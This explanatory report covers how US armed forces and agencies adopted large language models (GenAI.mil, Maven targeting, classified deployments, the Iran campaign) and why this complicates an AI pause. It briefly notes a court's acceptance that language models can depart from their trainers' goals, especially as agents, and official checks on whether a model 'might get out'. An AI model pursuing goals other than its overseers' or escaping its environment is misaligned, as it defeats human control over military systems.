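# Military and state use of generative AI, and why it complicates a pause or regulation

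## What counts as military or state use of generative AI, and what is a pause?

Generative AI is software that produces text, code, images or plans on request. Armed forces, intelligence services and civilian agencies now use it, mostly as large language models (LLMs), the technology behind chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. The United States government gets these models largely from the companies that sell them to everyone else. A safety law or an agreed pause in AI development would have to bind those companies, so it would also affect government and military use, even if its drafters had not considered that use.

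State use of generative AI covers any work that a government body, or a contractor on its behalf, does with a generative AI model, and military use is one part of it. American law treats "national security systems" as a separate category. These include information systems for intelligence activities or for the command and control of forces, and equipment that forms an integral part of a weapon. The definition appears in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), which decided a lawsuit between Anthropic and the Pentagon (the United States Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War). Anthropic's model, Claude, was used both within this category and outside it. Intelligence and defence agencies had used it since 2024, and the Treasury, the health department and the Department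 of Veterans Affairs also had access until February 2026, when President Trump told every agency to stop using it, an order the court held unlawful. The same product can therefore fall under a national-security exemption (a provision that takes military, defence or intelligence activity out of a law) at one agency and under the ordinary rules at another.

### One model, many jobs

An LLM is a neural network, which is a very large set of adjustable numbers, called weights, that turn an input into an output. Developers first train it on an enormous body of text. Given a stretch of text, the network assigns a probability to every word or word fragment that might come next. The training program then shifts the weights slightly so that the fragment that actually came next would have received a higher probability. It tries to reduce a penalty of −log p, where p is the probability the network gave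 to the right answer. The penalty is about 0.7 when p is one half and about 4.6 when p is one in a hundred, so the penalty for confident mistakes is large. After an immense number of these corrections, the weights encode a good deal of grammar, fact, programming language and patterns of argument, because all of these help predict what comes next.

Developers then tune the model on examples of good answers and reward it for answers that people or automatic checks rate highly. They use this tuning to train a text predictor to follow instructions and to refuse certain requests.

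After training, a model's weights stay fixed, and running the finished model is called inference. Training a frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time) takes a large amount of computing at once. Inference takes little computing for a single answer, but a lot in total when millions of people use the model. A pause that only halts training would therefore leave every copy of a finished model working.

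The same model can write a memo, a summary of intercepted messages or a computer program, because all three are text. The user only has to type a different request, and the model doesn't need retraining. With access to tools, such as a database or a command line, the model can also work as an agent, which carries out a task in many steps with little supervision. The court accepted as undisputed that LLMs can depart from the goals of the people who trained them, and that the risk grows when they act as agents.

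Earlier military AI was much narrower. Air University's *Project Maven Industry Day Pursues Artificial Intelligence for DoD Challenges* describes Project Maven, which the Pentagon launched in April 2017 to help analysts who had far more drone video than they could watch. In its founding memo, the Department of Defense gave the team one initial task, automating part of the work on that footage in the campaign against Islamic State. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, experts had advised officials to start with a narrow problem that had plenty of data, where no lives were at stake and an occasional failure would do no great harm. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* recounts that the team spent six months developing an algorithm that picked out features in video from ScanEagle reconnaissance drones, then sent it to the Middle East that December. This kind of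 classifier only labels images. It could not have written a report on what it found, and it would have needed new labelled footage to recognise a new kind of object.

A government could have banned drone-video classifiers in 2017 without affecting office software. Military and civilian uses of LLMs are harder to separate. The same training run produces a better assistant for both law firms and intelligence analysts, so stopping it would deny the improvement to both.

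### Four levels of use

Military and intelligence uses differ in how close the model's output stands to an act of force:

1. Office work: drafting, summarising, translating, writing routine code. Much of what happens on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's general chatbot platform, belongs here.
2. Analysis: sorting and summarising intelligence, so that somebody can form a view of what is going on.
3. Decision support for force: ranking possible targets or proposing plans of attack, while a person decides. The Maven Smart System, targeting software that grew out of the drone-video project, is the best-known case.
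4. Control of weapons: an autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human action.

The public evidence puts generative AI mostly in the first three. *Pentagon freezes out Anthropic as it signs deals with AI rivals* (Noury, 2026) reports that when the Pentagon announced agreements in May 2026 to put commercial models on classified networks, it listed the purposes as data synthesis, situational understanding and help with decisions. Those purposes are analysis and decision support, but they come from a buyer's press release, and outsiders have no count of what users type.

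Cyber operations don't fit this list well. A model that helps an officer write an intrusion tool is doing something close to office coding. An agent that breaks into a network by itself has taken a hostile action, so it belongs near the bottom of the list, even though it used no weapon in the usual sense.

The control of weapons has stayed mostly out of reach for generative AI, and the reasons given concern reliability, hardware and policy. Anthropic told the Pentagon that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given the consequences of a mistake. In *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), OpenAI argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model on an "edge device", meaning a computer on or near the weapon, whereas its own models run only in the cloud. The contract text that OpenAI published also cites a Pentagon directive requiring AI in autonomous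 and semi-autonomous systems to pass rigorous testing in realistic conditions before it is fielded.

The reliability argument seems the strongest of these today, but it is about current models and will weaken if they improve. The hardware argument applies to little beyond OpenAI's own service. Two of the other firms in the May agreements, the chipmaker Nvidia and the start-up Reflection, make open-source models, according to Newsmax's *Pentagon Makes Deals With 7 Tech Firms for AI on Classified Systems* (2026). Users can run an open model on any machine they have that is powerful enough. Newsmax also cites an unnamed person familiar with one company's agreement, who said that it calls for human oversight of missions in which AI systems act autonomously or semi-autonomously. At least one party to that agreement evidently expected such missions soon enough to want a clause about them.

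### How a commercial model reaches a classified network

Users normally reach a commercial model over the internet, on servers that its developer or a cloud company runs. They cannot send secret material to those servers, so the model has to run where the material is kept.

A developer first needs a security clearance. The Pentagon's counterintelligence agency vetted Anthropic for 18 months before granting it a Top Secret facility clearance, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. The developer then supplies a copy of its model to the Pentagon or a main contractor, which runs it on a cloud service for government customers. Microsoft, Google and Oracle, among others, run such services, some of which are "air-gapped", with no connection to the public internet.

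Officials then accredit the service by checking it against the rules for the data it will hold. The Pentagon grades cloud services by Impact Level. Levels 4 and 5 cover controlled unclassified information, which is sensitive but not secret. For instance, staff could put such information, but nothing classified, into a Level 5 chatbot under the Department of the Air Force's *NIPRGPT FAQ*. Level 6, which Google's air-gapped cloud has reached, is for Secret data (Palmer, 2025). The Defense Information Systems Agency issues the authorisations, according to Google Cloud's *DoD compliance scope for Distributed Cloud air-gapped*. A separate directive covers Top Secret intelligence systems.

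The first well-documented case was slow. Defense One's *'ChatGPT, plan my top-secret mission'* (2024) reported that Microsoft spent about 18 months preparing a copy of OpenAI's GPT-4 for its Top Secret cloud, where users could draft documents, write code and analyse information. The copy had no internet connection and was static. It could read the files that users gave it but could not learn from them, so it could not reveal secrets from one user's files in its answers to another. About 10,000 people could in theory use it, according to Fortune (2024). The service went live in May 2024, but intelligence officials still had to test and accredit it. Microsoft (2025) did not announce that it had authorisation to operate until January 2025, a little over two years after work began. Authorisation for Secret data followed in February, and by April Microsoft could offer OpenAI's models at every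 level of US government classification.

Pentagon head Pete Hegseth wants this to go far faster. Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026), a law firm's summary of his January 2026 strategy memo, describes an instruction to work with vendors so that the newest models are in service within 30 days of public release. Forecast International's *The U.S. DoD’s AI Acceleration Strategy* (2026) compares that target with Microsoft's 18 months and calls it a sharp break. The accreditors may not be able to keep up. ChatGPT joined the list of tools for unclassified military work only on 31 August 2026, after months of security testing, according to Tucker (2026), in *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*. On the classified side, seven companies had agreed by 1 May to deploy on networks at Level 6 and the higher Level 7. A few days later, Edwards (2026),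 in *Pentagon Signs Agreements With 8 Companies for Classified AI Deployment*, listed Oracle as an eighth.

Who can change the model once it is deployed depends on the contract. After Anthropic hands over its model, it cannot see the Pentagon's prompts, alter the deployed copy or shut it down. To update the model, Anthropic has to train a new one, which the cloud provider and the Pentagon each test before anyone uses it in operations. The Pentagon had earlier claimed that Anthropic might interfere with Claude during a war, but in court it offered nothing to rebut Anthropic's evidence on this point. That makes this account about as reliable as any public account of a classified system is likely to be.

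OpenAI, by contrast, says that it runs and updates its own safety software around the model, including classifiers (programs that flag forbidden uses), and that engineers and safety researchers with security clearances stay involved. The contract passages it published don't confirm this, because they cover permitted uses and not who operates the safety software. Google's terms are even less clear. TradingPedia's *Google reportedly secures classified AI deal with Pentagon* (2026) relays a report by The Information that Google must help adjust its safety filters when the government asks, but Reuters could not verify that report.

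### What "pause" can mean

People use the word "pause" for at least three different things. A training pause stops developers from training models larger or more capable than existing ones. A release pause allows training but withholds new models from users. A use pause allows both training and release but forbids particular applications, such as recommending targets. Any of these may bind one company, all the companies in one state, or developers in several states. A coordinated pause is an agreement among several developers or states to stop or slow a defined activity at the same time. It needs verification, which is a way for each party to check that the others are complying.

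State use complicates each kind of pause differently. A training pause would not shut down existing military models, since the copies on classified networks are finished and static. It would cut off the supply of successors, and Hegseth's 30-day target shows how much the Pentagon now counts on getting them. Political resistance is therefore likely, because officials who expect the next model have a reason to oppose a pause or ask for an exemption.

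The effect of a release pause depends on what counts as a release. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that it would deploy a new model, Mythos, for defensive cybersecurity work. It had briefed senior officials before anyone outside the company could use the model, and it later gave government partners access. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California cited news reports that the National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications, had begun to deploy it. A rule against public release would not prevent this kind of arrangement.

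A pause on use is hard to monitor. Anthropic's contract limits what the Pentagon may do with Claude, but the company has no technical means to enforce those limits and cannot see whether the Pentagon follows them. If OpenAI's description of its arrangement is right, a developer could detect some forbidden uses, but only while the model stays on a service that the developer helps to run.

The effect of a pause also depends on how many parties join it. A company that holds back alone may barely change what the military can do. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, told CNBC that when one partner would not work on the department's terms, officials made sure they had several others, Newsmax reported. A state that holds back alone has a similar worry that rival states will carry on, and it can neither replace those rivals nor easily inspect them.

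Whether state use obstructs a pause depends on what the pause covers (training, release or use) and whom it binds (one company, one state or many). The obstacle may be rivalry between states, secrecy that prevents verification, legal exemptions for national security, or dependence on models already in service.

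## How did large models spread through the United States military?

The American military began adopting LLMs in the same months as the first prominent call for a pause. On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large technological risks, published an open letter asking laboratories to stop training models more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. In late April Palantir, which sells data software to armed forces, demonstrated its Artificial Intelligence Platform (AIP) by showing an operator asking a chatbot about enemy units and possible responses. In May Scale AI, until then known mainly for preparing training data, said that the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps would run its LLM product Donovan on a classified network. Both products connect existing models to a customer's own data, so military adoption could have gone ahead even if every laboratory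 had complied with the letter.

The Pentagon's leadership moved more cautiously. In August 2023 Deputy Secretary of Defense Kathleen Hicks set up Task Force Lima to find out where generative AI could help the department and what risks it would bring. The task force collected and assessed proposed uses, but it did not give the workforce a chatbot. In December 2024 the Pentagon closed the task force and handed its work to a new unit, the AI Rapid Capabilities Cell, set up to get tools into use.

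Meanwhile, parts of the military built or bought their own chatbots. The Air Force Research Laboratory opened NIPRGPT, named after the military's unclassified network, in June 2024. The Army built CamoGPT. Ask Sage, a private company, sold a platform that let users choose among several commercial models. James Mazol, a deputy under secretary for research and engineering, later called the in-house models "homebrew" and said roughly 80,000 people in the department were using generative AI at the start of the second Trump administration (Harper, 2026, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’ as Pentagon pushes forward*).

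In the summer of 2025 the Pentagon awarded contracts directly to four frontier AI developers: OpenAI in June, and Google, Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI in July. Each contract was worth up to $200 million. The often-quoted total of $800 million is therefore a ceiling on spending and a poor guide to how much AI the Pentagon bought. *Pentagon gives 3 million workers access to special ChatGPT and Grok versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) traces the military versions of ChatGPT and Grok, xAI's chatbot, to these contracts.

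### GenAI.mil and the order to use it

On 9 December 2025 the Pentagon opened GenAI.mil, a platform built by the AI Rapid Capabilities Cell. It launched with a single model, Google's Gemini for Government. According to the Department of War's launch release, *The War Department Unleashes AI on New GenAI.mil Platform* (2025), military personnel, civilians and contractors could use it for sensitive but unclassified work. Federal Times reported that they needed only the department's common access card to log in.

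Many Defense Department personnel learned of the platform from a pop-up that read "I want YOU to use AI". A senior Army official told DefenseScoop that people in the office wondered whether someone had hacked their computers. The message was genuine. In an instruction that Joint Base San Antonio quoted in an article for its staff, Hegseth said he expected every member of the department to log in, learn the tool and work it into their routine immediately.

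Within two months, by early February 2026, every service except the Coast Guard, which belongs to the Department of Homeland Security in peacetime, had made GenAI.mil its standard platform, according to DefenseScoop's *5 out of 6 military branches have elevated GenAI.mil*. The Department of the Air Force began to phase out NIPRGPT in favour of GenAI.mil, according to Collins (2026) in *All About GenAI.mil Task Force, the Team Accelerating Pentagon’s AI Transformation*.

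Hegseth's AI strategy memo, issued in January 2026, a month after the launch, made GenAI.mil part of a larger adoption plan. Besides the 30-day target for fielding new models, the plan aims to remove bureaucratic obstacles and encourage experiments, according to *Pentagon AI User Base Hits 1.5M as Battlefield Integration Accelerates* (Smith, 2026). Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, divides the strategy into office operations, intelligence and warfighting, and says that warfighting is the main focus. GenAI.mil belongs almost entirely to the office part, so despite its many users, it is not the product that matters most to the people running the programme.

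### Announced in winter, available in August

For most of its first year, GenAI.mil had fewer models than the announcements suggested. An Air Force major who worked on the launch described it as a source of models from Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI (Lane, *Hanscom-based Cyber and Networks division key to AI innovation*), but only Google's was available.

The Pentagon signed an agreement to add Grok around the time of the launch, and Hegseth announced the addition again in January 2026. On 9 February, the Department of War's *GenAI.mil's Rapid Expansion Continues With OpenAI Partnership* promised ChatGPT to all three million personnel. Several outlets reported these planned additions as complete. MeriTalk, which covers government technology, called Grok the second model to join the platform. Breaking Defense's *ChatGPT will be available to 3 million military users on GenAI.mil* (2026)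 described ChatGPT as joining Grok and Gemini, and on 1 July Collins still listed Grok and ChatGPT as already added.

Staff could not use Grok or ChatGPT on the Pentagon's enterprise generative AI portal until 31 August 2026, more than eight months after officials first said that both would soon join Gemini there (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). Officials had made the same promise about Claude, but a dispute over the limits Anthropic set on its use derailed the plan.

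Tucker attributes some of the delay to preparing the environment in which the model would run. Work on a ChatGPT for sensitive data began in February and took more than six months, even though the data was unclassified. In June, an OpenAI official still expected to finish in early July. A former defence official called such preparation "arduous". The team has to find computing capacity, track each user's security conditions, compile the data the model will draw on and anticipate what people will ask it. While the Defense Information Systems Agency builds the environment, the National Security Agency looks for ways an attacker might get in or the model might get out.

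The delay also affects how to interpret the user counts, because Gemini was the only commercial model on GenAI.mil until the end of August. Until then, a legal or technical problem at Google alone could have left the platform without a frontier model.

### What is a "user"?

Officials' user counts rose from about 80,000 before GenAI.mil launched to 1.1 million in February 2026 and almost 1.7 million by the start of July, the last figure coming from *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions* (Kelley, 2026). In September Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, put the number at about 2 million a week at an event where he also rejected a slowdown in AI development. MeriTalk reported his figure as "up to 2 million people a week", but the headline of Graham (2026) was *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*.

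Michael made the most ambitious claim in June, when he told an audience at the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, that 1.5 million people were using AI every day. DefenseScoop's *1.5M people use GenAI.mil, Pentagon CTO says* (2026) quoted the remark but left "every day" out of its headline. The most detailed figures come from a LinkedIn post by Michael's office, which gives the numbers of prompts and documents as well as people. CDO Magazine (2026) summarised the post in May.

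| When (2026) | Who stated it | Figure | What it counts | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early February | A Pentagon official | 1.1 million | Unique users since launch | Breaking Defense |
| April | Jacob Glassman, a deputy assistant secretary | Over 1.2 million | Discrete users since launch | Collins |
| 20 May | Michael | About 1.5 million | The department's "AI user base" | Smith |
| May | Michael's office | 1.3 million | GenAI.mil users | CDO Magazine |
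| 12 June | Michael | 1.5 million | People using AI "every day" | DefenseScoop |
| Start of July | Stanley | Almost 1.7 million | GenAI.mil users | Kelley |
| 22 September | Mazol | 1.7 million | People who "have used" GenAI.mil | Harper |
| 22 September | Mazol | About 500,000 | People who seem to use it nearly every day | Harper |
| 23 September | Stanley | About 2 million | People using it in a week | MeriTalk, Graham |

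A "unique" or "discrete" user is normally anyone who has logged in at least once. The total can only rise, because it still includes people who tried the chatbot on the day of the pop-up and never came back. Hegseth had also told everyone to log in, so some of the early growth must have come from people following his instruction. Nobody has published figures that separate them from people who logged in out of interest.

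The starting figure of 80,000 is also imprecise. Mazol dated it to the start of the second Trump administration, in January 2025. Smith reports that Michael dated it to May 2025, but in June 2026 Michael dated it to December 2025. All three dates can be right only if use did not grow for most of 2025, so officials were probably repeating one rough estimate. The figure also leaves out anyone who used a public chatbot privately, which Michael believes many staff did. The twentyfold rise that officials cite therefore mixes new use with use that had previously gone uncounted.

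Michael's daily figure is almost certainly wrong for GenAI.mil, though Constantin (2026) repeated it in *The Pentagon's AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million*. His office's LinkedIn post gave just over 57 million prompts since the launch, or about half a million per working day for the whole department over the 118 or so weekdays between 9 December and 22 May. If 1.5 million people had been using the platform daily, they would have sent at least three times as many. Use was probably growing, so the average understates the level in June, but daily use would have had to triple in three weeks. Michael may have meant AI of every kind, or turned a total into a daily figure while speaking. Mazol's figure of half a million near-daily users in September fits the prompt data much better.

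The two September totals also conflict, because the platform cannot have had 2 million weekly users if only 1.7 million people had ever used it. Mazol's total had not changed since early July and may have been out of date. Stanley may have been rounding up or counting log-ins. By the more conservative numbers, a little over half of the department's three million people had tried GenAI.mil by September 2026, and roughly one in six used it on most days.

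### Job descriptions, reports to Congress and custom agents

Most of the uses that officials describe are clerical. Michael's first example was a job description, and his second was an annual report to Congress. He said staff could load their papers into the system and get a draft in five hours instead of 200. The Pentagon sent Congress about 1,400 reports in 2020, according to Collins, so similar savings across many reports would be large. Glassman described a team that had too few people to write its report. A week after he suggested GenAI.mil, the team told him the result was its best in five years. These are anecdotes from officials responsible for the programme, and neither official mentioned how long it took to check the draft.

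The suppliers expected similar uses. OpenAI's *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* lists policy summaries, contracting paperwork and compliance checklists among the uses. OpenAI and Pentagon officials told Tucker that they did not want to use the platform's models for combat.

Custom agents are the more novel part. In March 2026 Google announced Agent Designer, a tool for the platform that lets staff build an assistant for a recurring task with little or no programming. By April they had made 100,000 agents, a senior official said, and by June the Department of War was claiming hundreds of thousands. Many of these are probably closer to saved instructions than to software that acts on its own, since one suggested use is producing a list of action items. Michael's office had counted about 870,000 agent sessions by May, an average of fewer than nine for each of the 100,000 agents that existed in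 April. If some agents are in constant use, most of the others must rarely run.

The best-described agents come from a small task force that sends technical staff to work inside units. Its leader, Captain Ryan Hetrick, says that an agent built with cyber officers of the 101st Airborne Division cut one of their procedures from 100 hours to 15, according to MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy*. Another, built for the White House's World Cup task force, cut a reporting process from about 20 minutes to 90 seconds. These figures are not independent, since Hetrick's team built the agents, but they are more informative than a count of log-ins because they concern particular tasks.

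### Complaints, locked data and scarce computing

Users gave the platform mixed reviews, according to BGR's *The US Military Started Using An AI Chatbot*. Some praised it for memos, slides and award packages. Others doubted that it could do much else or that it improved on NIPRGPT, CamoGPT and Ask Sage. They also worried about invented facts, bias and leaks of sensitive information. One defence official called it "a collection of stovepiped commercial products that you lock yourself into", meaning the products don't work together and are hard to switch away from.

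Gemini for Government uses retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches a set of documents for relevant passages and adds them to the user's request, so that the model can draw on them as well as its training. The Pentagon said that this, together with results from Google Search, would dramatically reduce the risk of made-up answers. Some service members objected that stored web results could introduce errors of their own. Retrieval can reduce made-up answers and still introduce errors, because a model given a wrong document is likely to repeat the mistake.

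Retrieval is of little use if the software can't reach the right documents, and often it can't. A chatbot without access to stock records, for example, can't identify which spare parts are about to run out. MeriTalk reported that Stanley told a conference in September that much of the department's data sits in ageing systems that modern software cannot query. He also cited policy obstacles and poor metadata, the labels that record what a file is and who may see it. The Defense Logistics Agency, which handles about 13 billion transactions, is still working towards a single authoritative source for its supply data, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Officials Detail Push to Make Data Ready for Mission AI* (2026).

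Security is one argument for keeping some of these barriers. Garrett Lee, a sales executive at the security division of the technology company Broadcom, described a hypothetical AI system that combines maintenance schedules, supply data and deployment plans, each properly protected. If asked which units will struggle in the next 60 days, the system could produce an assessment of weaknesses that is more sensitive than any of its sources. Lee's company sells protection against such problems, but his argument doesn't depend on that.

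Computing capacity is also short. Stanley said in September that the spread of AI into every product scared him, mainly because the department and the industry lacked the capacity to run it. The Pentagon has asked for close to $30 billion in fiscal 2027 for supercomputers and related infrastructure. Michael argues that the department can't simply rent more space from commercial providers, because secret work needs isolated data centres that nobody else uses.

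Oversight has grown far more slowly than use. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the office in charge of responsible AI had filled three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026, when GenAI.mil already had a million users. Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026) adds that 29 of the 64 efforts in the Pentagon's responsible-AI plan were still incomplete in April. Officials told the auditors that the staff had been too busy to convene the department's working council on responsible AI, partly because they were writing guidance on generative AI.

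### Does the Pentagon depend on these models?

A department depends on a tool to the extent that its work would suffer without it, and user counts don't measure that. People wrote memos and reports to Congress before December 2025 and could do so again, but it would take more time. An outage would give some idea of how much more, but the Pentagon reported 100% uptime for the platform's first two months and has not described a failure since.

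The work that agents have taken over and the loss of alternatives are better signs of dependence than the headline totals. Glassman said the Pentagon used its 100,000 agents to absorb work left by a programme of voluntary resignations, just as the war with Iran was adding more. If an agent does the job of someone who has left, giving up the agent means hiring and training a person to replace it. The retirement of NIPRGPT also removes a fallback that the Air Force controlled. Mazol says frontier models will spread to the secret and top-secret networks too, where staff can't turn to a public chatbot if the official one disappears.

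Officials say that being able to choose among Gemini, ChatGPT and Grok keeps the military from being locked into one company. That choice would protect it far less under a coordinated pause, which would apply to all three companies at once.

A training pause would leave finished models in place, and even heavy daily use of them need not mean that the Pentagon needs better ones. Stanley's answer to the computing shortage was to match the size of the model to the job, to reduce the cost of inference. If a smaller model can draft a travel form or a job description well enough, halting the training of larger ones would do that part of the department little harm. Better models would matter more for agents that carry out long tasks, because small errors accumulate over many steps and a more reliable model would make more of these agents worth using.

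## What do large models do in intelligence, targeting and cyber operations?

People use GenAI.mil mostly for paperwork. The best-documented use of an LLM closer to the fighting is in the Maven Smart System, the software American forces use to find targets and plan strikes. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, a guide from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that Palantir builds the system and that Anthropic's Claude has supplied its language-model features. Maven reportedly had more than 20,000 users in May 2025. Palantir says the number doubles every six months, which would make it about 80,000 a year later. GenAI.mil has far more users, but the work of Maven's users feeds into decisions about whom and what to strike.

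### From a drone camera to a strike order

Maven combines drone video with satellite images, radar data, intercepted signals and written reports. In 2024 the version used by US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 sources, according to the journalist Katrina Manson, whose book on Project Maven is a source for CSIS. Analysts used to gather this material from separate systems, and sometimes from printouts. Drew Cukor, Project Maven's first director, says gathering it took 97% of their time and left 3% for analysis.

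A computer-vision model, a successor to the drone-video classifiers of 2017, then picks out the truck and labels it. The user sees a yellow box around it on the screen. An analyst checks the label and can correct it, and no step so far has used the LLM.

Users can query the LLM once there are labels and documents for it to search. An officer might ask where similar trucks have appeared that week, and the model would search the detections and reports and write an answer. It can also summarise documents that users upload. Until 2025, Sean Batir was Maven's chief technology officer at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite imagery. He told Manson that LLMs can process thousands of detections, find patterns over time and help analysts judge what an enemy intends and how to respond.

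At this step the officer sees text, which may be an answer, a summary or a list of possible actions. Text is harder to check than a yellow box. An analyst can see at a glance whether the box contains a truck, but has to open the original reports to find out whether a summary left something out.

Maven next matches the truck with a weapon. A recommendation algorithm, which CSIS describes separately from the LLM tools, proposes and ranks the forces that could carry out the strike. The user then compares them by distance, fuel and time to strike. The Decoder, citing the Guardian, reports that the system also factors in stockpiles and how weapons performed against similar targets, and uses "automated reasoning" to assess the legal grounds for a strike. A person then orders the strike on the same screen and watches the result through the sensor feeds. Pentagon policy still requires people to select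 every target, according to Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026).

Planners choose fixed targets, such as bases and headquarters, in advance, through a longer process than the one for moving targets such as trucks. Defense One describes this process, drawing on Shashank Joshi of The Economist. After a commander asks for options, intelligence staff compile a database of thousands of possible targets and a "no strike" list of places such as schools. A specialist matches targets to munitions, and a lawyer advises the commander on the consequences. Planners turn the database into a war plan, from which operations staff write orders for each unit.

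Maven shortens several of these stages. For a fixed target, though, the reviewer may be looking at a database entry that is years old, and faster software processes an outdated entry as quickly as a correct one.

### Does Claude choose targets?

In March 2026 the Washington Post reported, citing two people familiar with the process, that Maven and Claude together had generated hundreds of possible targets before the attack on Iran. The system gave exact coordinates and ranked the targets by importance (relayed in News, *US used AI-powered system to identify targets in Iran*, 2026). But Defense One describes Claude as an add-on that helps Maven's other parts work together and simplifies the operator's tasks, and says that Claude does not itself recommend targets. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) describes a still smaller role, in which Claude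 scans and summarises relevant documents.

These accounts could both be correct. The Post's sources were describing the combined output of Maven and Claude, so their account doesn't establish which part did the ranking. For example, an officer could ask Claude for the most important air-defence sites in a region, and Claude could pass the request to a ranking algorithm.

A model that summarises the evidence influences the choice of target through what it includes and leaves out, even if another program calculates the ranking. The distinction between summarising and ranking therefore matters less than Defense One suggests. The public evidence supports calling Claude part of a decision-support system, but it doesn't show Claude choosing a target by itself.

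### Caracas and Iran: what officials have confirmed

The first military operation widely reported to have involved Claude was the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in Caracas in January 2026. According to press reports, Pentagon leaders had planned the mission with Anthropic's tools, and CSIS notes that Claude reached them through an unspecified Palantir system. These accounts don't establish what Claude did in the planning. Albergotti gives Maduro as an example of the unknown or moving targets that military AI is mostly designed to help find. Searching for one man means reading many reports, so an LLM could plausibly have been used to summarise them, but this is a guess.

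More is publicly known about Operation Epic Fury, the American air and missile campaign against Iran that began on 28 February. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said in March that his forces were using a "variety of advanced AI tools" (O'Connor, 2026, *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*). The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* reports that senior officials said the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify top-priority targets and help choose weapons.

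Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, also said publicly in March that his company's products were integrated with Anthropic's. The evidence that Claude helped plan the strikes on Iran is weaker. The Wall Street Journal reported it first, and the Post's more detailed account relies on unnamed sources. The Pentagon did not immediately respond to the Post, and Anthropic and Palantir declined to comment.

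Later writers often drop this caveat. In August, *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) stated as fact that Central Command had used Claude through Maven to generate and prioritise roughly 1,000 targets in a day, but its linked source is the Post. The claim is probably true in outline, given Karp's remark and the officials' account of Maven, but its many repetitions add little to the original evidence.

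The military had come to rely on the model. Trump's order to stop using Anthropic's products came hours before the bombing began, but the Post's sources said the military would keep using Claude until it had a replacement. One of them said that if Anthropic tried to cut off access, the administration could use its legal powers to keep the technology.

The department wanted to replace Claude, but doing so was slow. Emil Michael said it had been "single-threaded" on one AI vendor and that fitting a model into classified systems took a lot of work. Palantir, however, says its software can run with different models.

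The Pentagon has increased its commitment to Maven. On 9 March Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered that it become a "program of record", which gives it a regular place in the budget. The department has requested $2.3 billion in fiscal 2027 funding for Maven and a companion system.

### How much faster?

American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and, by the White House's count, more than 13,000 in the first 38 days. That is an average of about 340 a day, roughly a third of the first day's rate.

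It is hard to determine how much of this came from AI. CSIS calls the first day a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven. NDTV's *'Let AI Do It'* (2026) reports that Cooper said it was double the scale of the "shock and awe" attack on Iraq in 2003. The two claims cannot both be right as counts of targets struck, because the 2003 attack was half as large by Cooper's account and took place 14 years before Project Maven began. Cooper's comparison is easier to interpret, since it refers to a particular campaign. Even a doubling may not be due to software, because the number of strikes also depends on aircraft, missiles and how many targets planners had prepared in peacetime.

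Claims about time saved vary just as widely. Cooper says AI lets planners do hours or days of work in seconds. One of the Post's sources said that decisions that once took weeks of preparation were now made in close to real time. An unnamed official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency told Manson that computer vision made targeting ten times faster and that LLMs made it another five times faster.

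The best-described comparison comes from exercises that the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps held in 2023 and 2024, in which roughly 20 people using Maven matched the performance of a targeting cell of more than 2,000 in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Claude can hardly explain that result, because Palantir and Anthropic did not announce their plan to bring it to classified networks until November 2024. Most of the reduction in staff must have come from putting the data in one place and from computer vision. The fivefold figure is the only one of these that isolates the effect of LLMs, and it comes from one anonymous official.

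Speed also stopped being the main constraint. By July Cooper had told the Pentagon and the White House that the list of targets in Iran "had been mostly exhausted", according to Axios's sources. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official now at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, told O'Connor that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory". If he is right, a more capable model would have produced more targets without bringing the war closer to an end. The campaign is good evidence that the Pentagon wants to keep its current models, but weaker evidence that it needs better ones.

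### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Airwars (2026), which tracks civilian casualties, counts at least 157 dead, most of them children. Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 teachers died. Michigan Public (2026) reported that in March a US official said a preliminary assessment had found the United States at fault, and that the military opened a formal investigation that month. As of June, the US government had not officially admitted causing the deaths and said only that the attack "correlated" with American strikes on a neighbouring base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps.

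The school had once been part of that base. The Washington Post and outside experts examined satellite images and found that the school had gained separate entrances by early 2016, according to an article in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). A play area was visible on Google Earth by 2017.

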